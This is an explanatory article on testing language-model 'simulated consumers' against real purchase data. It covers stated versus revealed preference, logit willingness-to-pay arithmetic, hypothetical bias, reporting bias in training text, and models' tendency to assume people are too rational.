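# Testing language-model predictions of human choices against what people actually chose

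## Stated choices, recorded choices and language models as simulated consumers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions in the role of a person. Researchers in marketing, economics and psychology use this ability to create simulated consumers. They describe a shopper to the model, ask what that shopper would buy, and treat the answers as a forecast of what real shoppers would do. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) report in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that several companies now sell access to whole populations of simulated respondents. Social scientists use them as pilot samples or in place of participants who are hard to recruit. The main attraction is speed, since simulation can reduce months of fieldwork to a few days. The accuracy of the forecasts depends a great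 deal on which human data they are compared with.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher describes a shopper to a language model and asks 100 times whether the shopper would buy a $6 pack of coffee. The model answers yes 55 times. When a survey firm asks real people the same question, 57% say yes, but the shop sells only 40 packs on a day when 100 shoppers pass the shelf. The model's estimate is therefore within 2 percentage points of the survey result but 15 points above the actual sales rate. A researcher who checks only the survey would report that the model predicts well, and a shopkeeper who relied on that report to order 55 packs for the day would have 15 left over.

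Using machines to learn what people want from what they have written presents the same difficulty. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and Martens note that a model that shops for a user never observes the user's preferences directly and has only the prompt, past behaviour and some demographic details as proxies. Written text is also a proxy, and often a poor record of the options people turned down. If predictions learned from text match what people say they would choose but not what they actually choose, an assistant that relies on them will buy things the user would not have bought.

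### What counts as a choice

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what people want. Revealed preference is what people's actual choices show about what they want when those choices have real consequences, as in sales records. Stated preference is what people say they want or would choose when nothing is at stake, as in surveys.

A stated or recorded choice means little without the choice set, which is all the options open to a person at the moment of choice, including doing nothing. Buying none of the products on offer is called the outside option. Shoppers rarely weigh every option, so economists also use the term consideration set for the part of the choice set that the person thought about.

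These definitions change how to interpret the coffee numbers. Suppose only 60 of the 100 passers-by looked at the coffee. The 40 sales are then 40% of the people who could have bought it and 67% of the people who thought about buying it. Every survey respondent belongs to the second group, because the question made them think about the coffee. The survey figure of 57% is therefore too high compared with the first percentage but too low compared with the second. Sales records leave out people who didn't buy, so researchers have to decide which of them to count.

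### From choices to willingness to pay

To compare a model with people at more than one price, researchers need a formula that links price to the chance of purchase. The usual one comes from random utility theory, which Reusens and colleagues summarise as U = V + ε. U is the value of an option to the chooser, V is the part that the option's measured features explain, and ε is everything the researcher cannot see. The chooser takes the option with the highest U. If the ε terms are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the chance of choosing option j has a simple form, the logit model:

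P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_0) + exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_n)]

Option 0 is the outside option, and by convention its V is zero, so that its term in the sum equals 1. For a product with one feature x and a price p, researchers typically write

V = a + b·x + c·p

where c is negative because people dislike paying. They then look for the values of a, b and c that best fit the observed choices.

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still take a product or feature. At that price, taking it and leaving it are equally good. Adding the feature raises V by b, and raising the price by d dollars changes V by c·d. The two cancel when b + c·d = 0, which gives

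willingness to pay for the feature = b / (−c)

Let a = 2.0 for the coffee, b = 0.6 for an organic label and c = −0.4 per dollar. The label is worth 0.6 / 0.4 = $1.50. The plain pack at $6 has V = 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the share of shoppers who buy it at the till is exp(−0.4) / [1 + exp(−0.4)], or about 40%. The organic pack at $7.50 also has V = −0.4 and sells equally well, because the label's value offsets the extra $1.50. Buying nothing has V = 0, so setting V to zero gives the willingness to pay for the whole pack, which is $5.00 without the label and $6.50 with it.

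The same ratio applies well beyond shopping. The documentation of pymargins, a statistics package, uses it to put a dollar value on an hour of travel time. However, both coefficients are estimates with errors, and when the denominator, c, is close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio greatly. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that the standard errors researchers attach to such ratios have a substantive problem, so a reported willingness to pay may be less certain than it looks.

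Price sensitivity is how fast the chance of purchase falls as price rises. It can be measured in log-odds or in purchase shares, and the two are easy to confuse. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of buying and the chance of not buying. Each extra dollar lowers the coffee's log-odds by 0.4 at every price, but the effect on its purchase share depends on the starting price. The share drops by 9 percentage points when the price rises from $6 to $7, and by fewer than 4 when it rises from $10 to $11.

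If all three coefficients are doubled, the label is still worth $1.50 because the factor of two cancels in the ratio, but raising the price from $6 to $7 now produces a 14-point drop. A simulated consumer can therefore match people's willingness to pay for a feature and still react far too sharply to price, so willingness to pay and price sensitivity are separate tests.

The formula also shows the effect of omitting the outside option. When the plain and organic packs are both offered at $6, the model predicts 23% for the plain pack, 42% for the organic one and 35% for neither. Without the "neither" option, the shares become 35% and 65%. The odds between the two packs are the same, but the shares no longer show how many people buy coffee at all. The logit model assumes that these odds stay constant. Real shoppers violate this assumption when two products are close substitutes, and richer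 models relax it.

### Five human benchmarks, by what the chooser has at stake

Researchers have compared simulated consumers with human data of very different weight.

| Benchmark | What the chooser has at stake | What the researcher knows about the options |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical survey | Nothing | All of them, having written the list |
| Choice with real payment | The price of one good, sometimes out of money the experimenter supplied | All the options in the experiment |
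| Laboratory game | A usually modest sum, under written rules | All the options in the game |
| Field experiment | Usually the person's own money or time, in ordinary life | The option the experimenter varied, and part of the rest |
| Transaction record | The person's own money | What sold; the rest only if the shop kept records of stock and prices |

The second and third rows could be swapped, since both involve real money. The trade-off between the last two columns matters more. As the stakes rise, researchers know less about which options people were choosing from, so the most realistic benchmark is also the one where they can most easily get the list of alternatives wrong.

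*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the main methods that use real purchases to get honest answers about what people would pay. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant names the most they would pay, and then a random draw sets the price. If the price is at or below the stated amount, the participant must buy at that price; otherwise, they cannot buy. Someone who values a coffee at $5 but says $7 might have to pay $6 for it, and if they say $4, they might miss the chance to buy it at $4.50. The truth is the best answer because the stated amount never sets the price. A Vickrey auction works on the same principle, since the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

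Conjoint studies are surveys that infer the value of features from repeated choices between product profiles. These choices are normally hypothetical, but researchers can pick one of each participant's choices at random and make it binding. A good conjoint study also includes a "no choice" answer, which serves as the outside option. Schmidt and Bijmolt define willingness to pay relative to this option, as the coffee example did.

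Even the paid experiments do not fully reproduce ordinary life. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour in laboratory games relates only moderately to behaviour in the field. Evidence that a model plays such a game as people do is therefore not yet evidence that it can predict how they shop.

### How far stated values exceed paid ones

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Economists have measured it since the 1970s, usually as the ratio of the stated amount to the paid amount. It became legally important after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when lawyers had to put a price on the damage to nature.

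Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 such ratios from 28 studies, keeping only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real question. The median ratio was 1.35 and the mean 2.60. The ten largest ratios, which averaged 10.3, raised the mean well above the median; the other 73 averaged 1.54. The claim that people overstate by a factor of two or three therefore describes the mean, but most comparisons found much less overstatement.

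The bias also grew with the stated amount. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest regression, a stated $10 corresponded to a ratio of about 1, $21.50 to 1.5 and $32.50 to 2. Part of this increase could be arithmetic, because the stated amount is also the ratio's numerator, so any answer that is too high by accident raises both.

Schmidt and Bijmolt studied only consumer products and services, leaving out public goods such as clean water. Across 115 comparisons from 77 studies, they found an average overstatement of 21%. Other meta-analyses found more. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, drew on 131 studies and found that people said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, also reports a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is lower partly because of the goods they studied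 and partly because of their method. They averaged the logarithms of the ratios of stated to actual spending, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and dropped two comparisons with ratios of about eight and nine. For an ordinary consumer product, 21% is probably the better starting point.

The two analyses seem to disagree about whether asking people to choose reduces bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named a figure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias in conjoint studies than in direct questions. For an everyday product, their model predicts an overstatement of 19% with conjoint and 9% with direct questions. But Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a price as a choice, together with conjoint, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Both results can hold if yes-or-no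 questions produce little bias and conjoint produces more. A language model that simulates consumers and perfectly reproduces a hypothetical conjoint study will also reproduce its overstatement.

None of these ratios applies directly to a share of buyers. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes, since a ratio of percentages means something different from a ratio of dollar amounts. The logit model can be used to convert an overstatement in dollars into a change in share, if one assumes that price sensitivity in log-odds stays the same. With the coffee worth $5 in real payments, an overstatement of 35% raises the share who say yes at $6 from 40% to 57%, the survey figure in the example. The 9% overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts for a direct question about an everyday product would raise it only to about 45%. The remaining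 12 points would need another cause, and an obvious candidate is the shoppers who never looked at the shelf.

Researchers often try to reduce hypothetical bias with "cheap talk", a short script that tells respondents about the bias before they answer. According to Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, Penn and Hu found that such scripts cut the gap by 41%. Results in choice experiments are less consistent. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve articles that tested a published script, and only three found that it clearly worked. Hu also told Crane that he takes the "real" spending in these studies "with a grain of salt", because people in an experiment are not in a shop.

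A wrong level does not imply a wrong response to change. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, separates the two. The usual measure of hypothetical bias compares average answers with and without real stakes. An experimenter who varies something, such as a label or a price, needs a different quantity:

bias in the effect = (effect with hypothetical stakes) − (effect with real stakes)

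In the coffee example, the inflated survey overstates the share of people who buy by about 17 points at both $6 and $7, but it shows a 10-point drop between those prices, close to the 9-point drop in actual purchases. Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment, and found that the bias in levels and the bias in treatment effects sometimes had opposite signs. A survey can therefore be a poor benchmark for how many people buy but a tolerable one for how they react to a price rise, or the reverse, and only data with real stakes can settle which.

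### How researchers build a simulated consumer

A simulated consumer starts with a persona, the description of a person given to the model before it answers. Kutzner and colleagues describe personas ranging from a single demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Without a persona, the answers lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people. Interview transcripts have improved predictions for the people interviewed, but Kutzner and colleagues leave open whether more detail always makes the answers more valid. Reusens and colleagues note that models do not keep to a persona consistently, especially one with unusual tastes, and that they fall back on stereotypes. Some researchers therefore add examples of a person's past choices to the prompt, or fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

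The question comes next. It lists the product, the price and whatever alternatives the researcher thinks to include, so the researcher defines the choice set. If the prompt doesn't mention that the shopper may leave without buying, the model has to add that option itself or answer without it.

The researcher then asks the question many times. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. Repeating the question for one persona measures how much the model's answers vary for that persona. If the researcher asks many personas once each, the answers also vary because the personas differ. A researcher who doesn't separate these two sources of variation can't tell whether the simulated shoppers disagree with one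 another or whether each shopper's answer changes from run to run.

Last, the researcher aggregates the answers. The simplest summary is the share of yeses at each price. With enough prices and features, the researcher can fit the logit model to the simulated answers exactly as to human ones and compare the coefficients. The 55 yeses in 100 runs have a standard error of about 5 points. Using 10,000 runs would reduce that to half a point, but it would not close the 15-point gap between the model's answers and actual sales, because more runs only measure the model's answers more precisely. Work of this kind often reports very narrow error bars around wrong numbers.

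Some of the miss may be beyond any predictor. People with the same description, facing the same coffee at the same price, do different things, and no forecast that knows only the description and the price can call each case correctly. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness that allows for this:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

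If a naive guess misses by 20 points on average, the best possible rule by 8 and the model by 11, then the model removes 9 of the 12 points of error that any rule could remove. Its completeness is 0.75. Where the data contain many choices under identical conditions, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by taking the best single prediction for each condition. Shop records seldom repeat conditions this way. Liang notes that researchers then use the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm trained on the same data as an estimate, though the algorithm may be less accurate than the best possible rule.

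## How written accounts leave out the options people turned down

A language model used to simulate consumers learns about shopping mainly from what people have chosen to write about it. Information can drop out at each of the several steps between a decision in a shop and the model's training text. Choice-set distortion is a systematic difference between the options a text mentions and the options the chooser had. A model trained on distorted accounts could forecast badly even if its training went well and the prompt was good.

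### From the shelf to the training data

Suppose a shopper sees six coffees, considers three of them and buys a pack for $6. She later posts a review saying that the coffee is smooth and that she would buy it again. The review names the coffee she chose but omits the price, the two others she considered, the three she ignored and the option of buying nothing. Another shopper decides that $6 is too much for the same pack and doesn't buy it. He has nothing to review, and some shops accept reviews only from buyers.

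People sometimes write about things they didn't buy. They ask a forum to help them choose between two laptops, complain about a price rise, or explain why they gave up on a brand. Few people do this for a pack of coffee, so the distortion is probably worst for cheap, routine purchases, though this is a guess based on how people write, not a measurement.

Buyers who write reviews are also unusual. People mostly buy what they expect to like, and those with strong opinions about a purchase are more likely to review it than those with mild ones. As a result, star ratings often form a J shape, with many fives, a smaller group of ones and little in between. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) reports that hotel guests are more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, although the effect is weaker among guests who know the posting process well. *Self-Selection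 and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (2008) examines products whose early buyers want different things from later buyers, and warns that readers of the first reviews may not correct for the difference. A language model trained on those reviews could likewise pick up the early buyers' tastes.

Price is another common omission. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, point out that reviews may not mention the price, other key features of the product or the customer's income. Many prices that do appear online are asking prices from catalogues and advertisements. An asking price of $6 shows that a seller hoped to find buyers at that price, but it doesn't show how many shoppers refused. Brand and colleagues were concerned that a model's estimate of what shoppers would pay might simply reflect listed prices.

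According to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), developers then exclude some written sources and give others more weight, using criteria they do not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot count the accounts of refused purchases in most commercial models' training data.

### Reporting bias, and whether models overcome it

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

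The count for the Academy Awards comes closest to a shopping decision, because voters choose a winner from a set of nominees. "Won the academy award" appeared 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times, even though nominees outnumber winners. People wrote about the option that won far more often than about the list it came from.

Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly through the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the listener can infer the second part. Speakers also prefer topics that interest people. A customer who buys 20 products has passed hundreds of others, but not buying something is so ordinary that an account of those products would be neither informative nor interesting.

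Some sentences do reveal what writers usually leave unsaid. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks. Similarly, a shopper might write "I paid $6 even though the shop's own brand was $4", which mentions a competing product and its price and suggests that many people would have bought the cheaper pack. A model that learned from enough sentences like these could recover part of what reviews omit.

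Early language models only partly overcame reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the earlier experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than phrase counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying. On a standard measure of distance from the true frequencies, where lower is better, the phrase counts scored 2.94 and the three models between 3.08 and 3.77. Adding sentences such as "but it didn't break" to help the models predict outcomes usually reduced their accuracy, and Shwartz and Choi noted that the models were not sensitive to negation. This weakness matters for shopping because accounts of refused purchases usually contain negation.

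Research on colour suggests that larger models are less misled by what writers leave out. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' answers about the colours of objects matched the text more closely than they matched human perception. In Google's collection of digitised books, for instance, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", since writers see no need to mention that a banana is yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on 521 objects. Picking the colour that most often accompanied an object in books gave the right answer 36% of the time, and small models did about as well. The largest model, PaLM, reached 65% when given five examples. For objects with a single typical colour, GPT-3 reached 82%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements but not to the phrase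 counts, so a model can learn a fact that people rarely write down.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, are less optimistic about models that combine images and text. People who caption a picture seldom mention what is absent from it. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection from the web, contain a real negation. They gave models four attributes and asked which one an object in a photograph lacked. Models trained on the English LAION captions were right 12% to 13% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and extra data and larger models barely helped. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, scored 65%, and people scored 100%. Asking for the missing information worked much better than collecting more captions. Under ordinary instructions, 2 of 100 captions contained a negation, compared with 52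 when the instructions requested one.

Both sets of results come from models that newer ones have replaced, and neither concerns shopping. They may differ because some missing facts can be inferred from other text more easily than others. The colour of a banana, for example, can be inferred from recipes, cartoons and remarks about ripening fruit. The list of coffees on a shelf can probably be inferred too, because catalogues and price comparisons include the ones that reviewers leave out. The percentage of shoppers who turned each coffee down is much harder to infer, because few people outside shops and research departments record it. A large model may therefore list the available coffees accurately but still be wrong about how often people buy nothing.

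### What the posts of 100 shoppers would show

An example shows how large the distortion could be. Of every 100 shoppers who see a product, 20 buy it when it costs $4 and 10 buy it when it costs $6. Buyers post about the product 10% of the time. Non-buyers post 0.5% of the time, perhaps to say they decided against it. All the posts are honest.

| | Price $4 | Price $6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
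| Buyers among 100 shoppers | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Posts by buyers | 2 | 1 | |
| Posts by non-buyers | 0.40 | 0.45 | |
| Buyers' share of all posts | 83% | 69% | −17% |
| Log-odds of purchase, shoppers | −1.39 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| Log-odds of purchase, posts | 1.61 | 0.80 | −0.81 |

Someone who treated the posts as a sample of shoppers would conclude that most people buy the product at either price. They would also think that demand falls by 17% when the price rises to $6, when it actually halves. But they would overestimate the fall in percentage points, since the purchase share falls by 14 points in the posts and by 10 among shoppers.

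The log-odds explain this pattern. Buyers are 20 times as likely to post as non-buyers, so

odds of purchase in the posts = 20 × odds of purchase among shoppers

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds in the posts = ln 20 + log-odds among shoppers

The log-odds in the posts differ from those among shoppers by the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, at both prices. The posts therefore give a badly wrong level of demand, but the slope in log-odds is −0.41 per dollar in both groups. In the logit model, only the intercept a changes, while the price coefficient c and the feature coefficient b stay the same.

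The distortion therefore doesn't change the estimated willingness to pay for a feature, b / (−c), but it does change the estimate for the whole product, which depends on a. The true price at which half of all shoppers would buy is $0.58, while the estimate from the posts is $7.97.

Statisticians call this outcome-dependent sampling, because a person's chance of entering the sample depends on what they chose. Manski and Lerman (1977) analysed it in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*. A researcher who wants to know why people take the train can save money by interviewing passengers at the station and drivers in car parks, but the numbers of passengers and drivers in the sample then depend on where the interviews took place. Manski and Lerman showed how to correct the estimates by weighting each answer by its group's share of the population divided by that group's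 share of the sample. They also reported Daniel McFadden's result that, in a logit model with an intercept for each option, estimates from such a sample are wrong only in the intercepts.

In the example, the right weights would count each non-buyer's post 20 times as heavily as a buyer's. One reliable sales figure would work just as well. If the shop reports that 20% of shoppers buy at $4, an analyst can work out that the log-odds in the posts are 3.0 too high, subtract that amount at every price, and find that 10% buy at $6. Developers who assemble training text don't have the weights, and for most products they don't have the sales figure either.

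### When posting depends on price or taste

The slope survives only if the ratio between the two posting rates is the same at every price. If the ratio changes with price, the change adds directly to the slope:

slope in the posts = true slope + change in ln(buyers' posting rate / non-buyers' posting rate) per dollar

If people like to write about a bargain, buyers might post 15% of the time at $4 and 10% at $6. The log-odds slope estimated from the posts is then −0.61 per dollar, which overstates price sensitivity by half. Complaints about high prices have a similar effect. If buyers post 10% of the time at both prices, but non-buyers post 0.5% of the time at $4 and 1% at $6, the slope is −0.75.

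Buyers might also post more often when they have spent more, because the purchase matters more to them. If their posting rate rises from 10% at $4 to 15% at $6, the slope in the posts is −0.20, half its true size. If it rises to 22.5%, buyers write 83% of the posts at both prices, and demand appears not to respond to price. These habits have opposite effects, so nobody can say from theory alone whether the posts exaggerate or understate the response to price.

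Taste can distort the estimated value of a feature in the same way. In the earlier coffee example, the organic label was worth $1.50, from b = 0.6 and c = −0.4. If people who buy the organic pack post twice as often as people who buy the plain one, b appears to rise by ln 2, or 0.69, and the label seems to be worth $3.23. Reviewers are often enthusiasts, so this kind of error seems likely for features that attract a devoted minority.

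If non-buyers never post, the purchase rate in the posts is 100% at each price, so the log-odds are infinite and there is no slope to estimate. The number of posts still falls from 2 to 1 per 100 shoppers, but a reader can't interpret that fall without knowing how many shoppers saw each price and whether price affected how likely buyers were to post. Reviews do not normally contain either fact. Weighting cannot help, since there are no posts by non-buyers to weight.

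Posts by buyers alone can still show how price affects the choice between products, because the logit odds between two coffees do not depend on the outside option. An analyst with enough posts about both coffees could estimate c from those odds if the posts give both prices and buyers of the two coffees are equally likely to post. But this requires reviewers to name the rival coffee, and the estimate depends heavily on which one they name.

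### Why it matters which rivals people name

McFadden dealt with missing rivals in *Modelling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978). A household looking for a home can choose from thousands, too many for the computers of the time to handle. He showed that a researcher can keep the chosen home, add a small random selection of the others and discard the rest. The logit coefficients remain correct on average in large samples, because random selection favors no option over another. If reviews named a random handful of rivals, omitting the others would therefore do little harm to the estimates.

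When people write about a choice, they rarely pick at random which rejected options to mention. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each buy one of three coffees that differ only in price, at $4, $5 and $6. If the true price coefficient is −0.4 per dollar, a logit model predicts sales of 472, 316 and 212 packs. Each buyer then writes a review that names the pack they bought, one rival and both prices, and an analyst fits a logit model to these pairs.

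| Which rival the buyers name | Price coefficient from the reviews |
|---|---|
| Either of the other two, at random | −0.40 |
| The more attractive (cheaper) of the other two | +0.34 |
| The less attractive (dearer) of the other two | −1.15 |

Suppose buyers mention the more attractive of the packs they turned down. Those who bought the $4 pack then compare it with the $5 one, and everyone else compares their purchase with the $4 pack. Every review that mentions both the $4 and $6 packs therefore comes from someone who bought the $6 one, and the analyst concludes that shoppers prefer to pay more. If buyers instead mention the less attractive pack, perhaps to make their purchase look sensible, price seems to matter almost three times as much as it does.

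McFadden also gave a correction for selective lists, which uses the probability that each list would have arisen if the person had chosen a different option on it. In the case that produced +0.34, a buyer of the $4 pack never names the $6 pack, so that probability is zero and the correction fails for reviews that compare those two packs. The analyst would have to discard them and use only the comparisons between the $4 and $5 packs, which give −0.40. Doing so requires knowing how reviewers choose their comparisons, and analysts seldom know this.

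Economists who work with sales records face a related problem, because they may assume that shoppers had more options than they did. If the $4 pack had sold out, a customer's purchase of the $6 pack doesn't show whether she would rather have saved $2.

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) reviews ways to estimate preferences when the options people turned down were not recorded. One is to compare only options that a person must have had. If a shopper bought coffee A in March and coffee B in April, and the shop's range did not change, both coffees were available each time. Under the logit model, comparisons within this smaller set still give the right coefficients. A one-line review does not contain this kind of evidence, but a long blog post by someone who has tried several coffees over the years might.

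Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider before They Choose?*, estimate how many people were paying attention from the way demand responds to prices. If everyone considers every option, a $1 rise in A's price changes the demand for B exactly as much as a $1 rise in B's price changes the demand for A. Inattention breaks this symmetry. For example, many people don't compare insurance plans until the price of their own plan goes up, so they don't notice when a rival's price changes. The size of the asymmetry gives the estimate. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked the method in a laboratory experiment where they knew what each participant had considered. The method needs market shares at many prices, which ordinary writing about products does not provide.

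The same problem arises when a machine infers what someone wants from their behaviour. A robot that learns from human demonstrations or corrections treats each one as roughly the best choice from a set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the robot has the wrong set. Some errors made no difference on average, but others led the robot to infer the opposite of what it should have, much like the analyst who concluded that shoppers enjoy high prices. A shopping assistant could make this kind of mistake by assuming that its user had rejected a cheaper product that was actually out of stock.

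### Does training text resemble revealed preference?

Researchers disagree about how serious this is for language models. In the 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues call the objection that models learn from what people say, not what they do, "only superficially persuasive". They argue that much of the training text shows people working out how to handle an economic problem, admitting their true intentions to third parties, or recording purchases and ratings. They give the example of a builder who reads the other side's notes upside down during negotiations, because people often write down and underline the price they would settle for. Brand and colleagues read Horton as concluding in 2023 that the training text is closer to revealed preference than stated preference.

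Brand and colleagues are more cautious. They say the text contains both kinds of evidence, since people comment online on purchases they have made and on ones they are considering. But they add that these comments are neither a representative sample of actual sales nor answers to survey questions. They ask whether a model will decline a $100 candy bar, an offer that hardly anyone has had reason to write about refusing.

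The two positions mostly address different concerns. Horton and colleagues defend the text against the charge that people misreport what they want. They are persuasive on that point, since people who describe a purchase to strangers often have no reason to lie. Brand and colleagues are concerned with who writes and about what. In the example of the 100 shoppers, every post described a real decision at a real price, but the purchase rate was still wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Honest records of purchases show revealed preference only when the reader also knows the choice set.

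Horton and colleagues accept that self-presentation filters what people write and that the training data are neither complete nor representative. They offer two reasons why this may matter less than it seems. One is that a model does not return an average of its training data. A model trained on millions of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce numbers across the whole range, not always 0.5. This answers the worry that simulated consumers will all give the same reply well, but it does not correct for selection in what people write. A model that drew its answers faithfully from the posts in the example would still answer yes 83% of the time at $4.

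Their other reason is that economists often ask questions that an unrepresentative sample can answer. For example, demand falls as price rises among nearly all groups of people. The example of the 100 shoppers supports them as long as posting does not depend on price, because only the size of the response was wrong, not its direction. The example of the three coffees shows that selective comparisons can reverse the direction too. A model would probably still get the direction right, because its training text also includes many general statements that people prefer lower prices.

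Those general statements point to what may be the best argument for Horton and colleagues' position. Models learn from published social science as well as from everyday writing, and some of that research uses sales data that include the people who bought nothing. A model could in principle use that research to correct the impression that reviews give. How often it does so for a particular brand of coffee would have to be measured, and Horton and colleagues say that results from simulations still need confirmation with human data.

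### The errors this would produce

If a model's answers followed the text in the way the posts did, it would say yes too often, but by different amounts at different purchase rates. With a shift of 3.0 in log-odds, a true purchase rate of 1% becomes 17%, a rate of 18% becomes 81% and a rate of 90% becomes 99%. The gap is widest, at about 63 percentage points, for products that roughly one shopper in five buys, and it narrows towards both ends. The shift for a real product could be smaller or larger than 3.0, which would move the peak, but with any constant shift the gap would still be widest at some intermediate rate and narrow on either side.

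Unless price affects who writes, a model trained on such accounts would underestimate the percentage change in sales when a price changes, but get the change in log-odds roughly right. It would estimate what people would pay for a feature more accurately than what they would pay for the whole product, except for features with unusually vocal fans. It would also predict the split between two coffees better than the number of people who buy neither, provided that reviewers do not pick their comparisons selectively. Its errors should be larger for goods such as coffee than for laptops or cars, because people write more often about the laptops and cars they decided against.

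This is still an untested hypothesis about language models. The arithmetic holds for anyone who counts posts, but a model does more than count posts, and the studies of colour show that a large model can depart from the frequencies in its text. A model could also accept too many offers because its developers trained it to be agreeable, and it would then do so even if it had learned from a perfect record of every shopper. An experiment that controls the training text, for example by training a model only on records of purchases, gives more direct evidence than comparing finished models with sales figures.

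## Errors that come from the model: assumed rationality, too little variety and recalled answers

Some predictions would still be wrong even if every text listed all the options its writer had. Choices between gambles show this most clearly, because the researcher can describe both gambles in full, with their prizes and odds, and the participant has to take one of them. A wrong prediction then can't come from an option missing from the prompt.

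### Forecasts that make people too rational

The expected value of a gamble is its average prize over many plays. An 80% chance of $4 has an expected value of $3.20, yet many people prefer a certain $3. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' predictions account for such choices. The researchers asked five models from 2024 which gamble a participant would choose in each of 9,831 problems from choices13k, a public dataset in which at least 15 people answered each problem. They tested each model with two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and one asking it to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

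| GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human choices | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with the higher expected value | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Mean squared error against human choices | 0.137 | 0.160 |

Reasoning moved the forecasts much closer to the gamble with the higher expected value, but hardly any closer to what people chose. Human choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48, while GPT-4o's reasoned forecasts correlated at 0.94. The reported errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of the problems. The same arithmetic gives about 74% for people, if the human figure is based on what the majority chose.

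GPT-4-Turbo's squared error rose because its reasoned forecasts did not allow for people choosing differently from one another. In a trial of 1,000 problems, repeated runs on the same problem always gave the same answer. If 70 of 100 people take a gamble, a forecast that everyone will take it gets the majority choice right but overestimates the share by 30 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

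One possible cause is the training text. Liu and colleagues point out that editing removes mistakes and bad logic from books, articles and blog posts, so published text may contain better reasoning than people use when they choose. Such editing is also a kind of selection, but a complete list of rejected options would not correct it.

Training in mathematics may be another cause of assumed rationality. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles, presented in several ways. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with a rule that always takes the higher expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people depart from the rule. The mathematical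 version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, also followed expected value far more closely than the ordinary version.

Ge and colleagues measured the models' own choices, not the models' predictions of what people would choose. The difference may be small in practice, since Liu and colleagues tested both with GPT-4o and found correlations with expected value of 0.90 and 0.94.

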